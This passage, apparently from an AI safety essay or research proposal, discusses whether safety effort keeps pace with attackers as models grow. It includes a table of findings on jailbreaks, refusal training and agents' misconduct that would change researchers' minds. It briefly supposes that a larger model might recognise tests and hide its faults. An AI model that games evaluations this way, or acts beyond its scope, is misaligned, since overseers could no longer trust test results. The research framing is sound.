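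Suppose, with invented numbers, that doubling the safety effort triples the time an attacker needs. If this holds for models of every size, developers can keep getting the same protection for the same effort. If doubling the effort on a larger model only doubles the attacker's time, tripling that time takes three times the effort. If doubling the effort multiplies the time by only 1.3, tripling it takes about 18 times the effort, and even a large safety effort will soon be inadequate.

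Attackers get better tools as AI improves, so the researchers should repeat the test with attack programs built on a model as capable as the one under attack. A defence that keeps working against an attacker with fixed tools might fail against one whose tools improve.

This study's main weakness is that it has to extrapolate. A trend across four model sizes could break at the fifth, for instance if that model recognised tests well enough to hide its faults. The researchers should therefore publish a prediction for each new generation before anyone tests it. Several correct predictions in a row would be good evidence that the trend is real, though no test on today's systems can fully settle a claim about systems far smarter than people.

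Outsiders could run a small version on open-weight models. For the most capable systems, developers would have to give outsiders access to the models and reveal how much they spend on safety, which competing companies may be reluctant to do.

### Findings that should change minds

Everyone in the dispute should be able to name a result that would count against their position. The table assumes that independent testers ran the studies and announced beforehand what would count as success.

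| Finding | Claim it would raise | Claim it would lower | Who should reconsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot has 300,000 realistic conversations with suicidal teenagers, never gives practical help with a method, and still talks to them usefully | Guardrails can make this harm rare in ordinary use | Training cannot reliably prevent even simple harms | People who think guardrails cannot work |
| After years of well-funded effort, several companies still fail the same test often | The obstacle is technical | Companies could prevent simple harms if they tried | People who blame neglect |
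| Sixty expert teams fail to find a universal jailbreak within a stated budget | Developers can make attacks expensive | Any expert can cheaply break any system | People who regard every guardrail as a formality |
| Beginners with guarded chatbots do as well as those with unguarded ones, and both do much better than people with only the internet | Misuse is a practical danger that current guardrails do not reduce | Layers of guardrails keep serious harm rare | Developers who rely on those layers |
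| More refusal training, with nothing else changed, also keeps agents within scope | Simple failures and agents' misconduct share a cause | Jailbreaks have no bearing on loss of control | People who dismiss simple failures |
| More refusal training has no effect on agents, and the correlation disappears within each company | Each danger needs its own solution | Chatbot failures predict loss of control | People who cite Grok's images as a warning of catastrophe |
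| The same rise in safety effort buys less protection with each generation | Stronger systems will be harder to control | Developers can keep up by spending a little more | People who expect safety to keep pace |
| Protection keeps its price for several generations, as researchers predicted, in tests that the models did not recognise | Present methods may extend to stronger systems | Control will fail as capability grows | People who expect present methods to fail |
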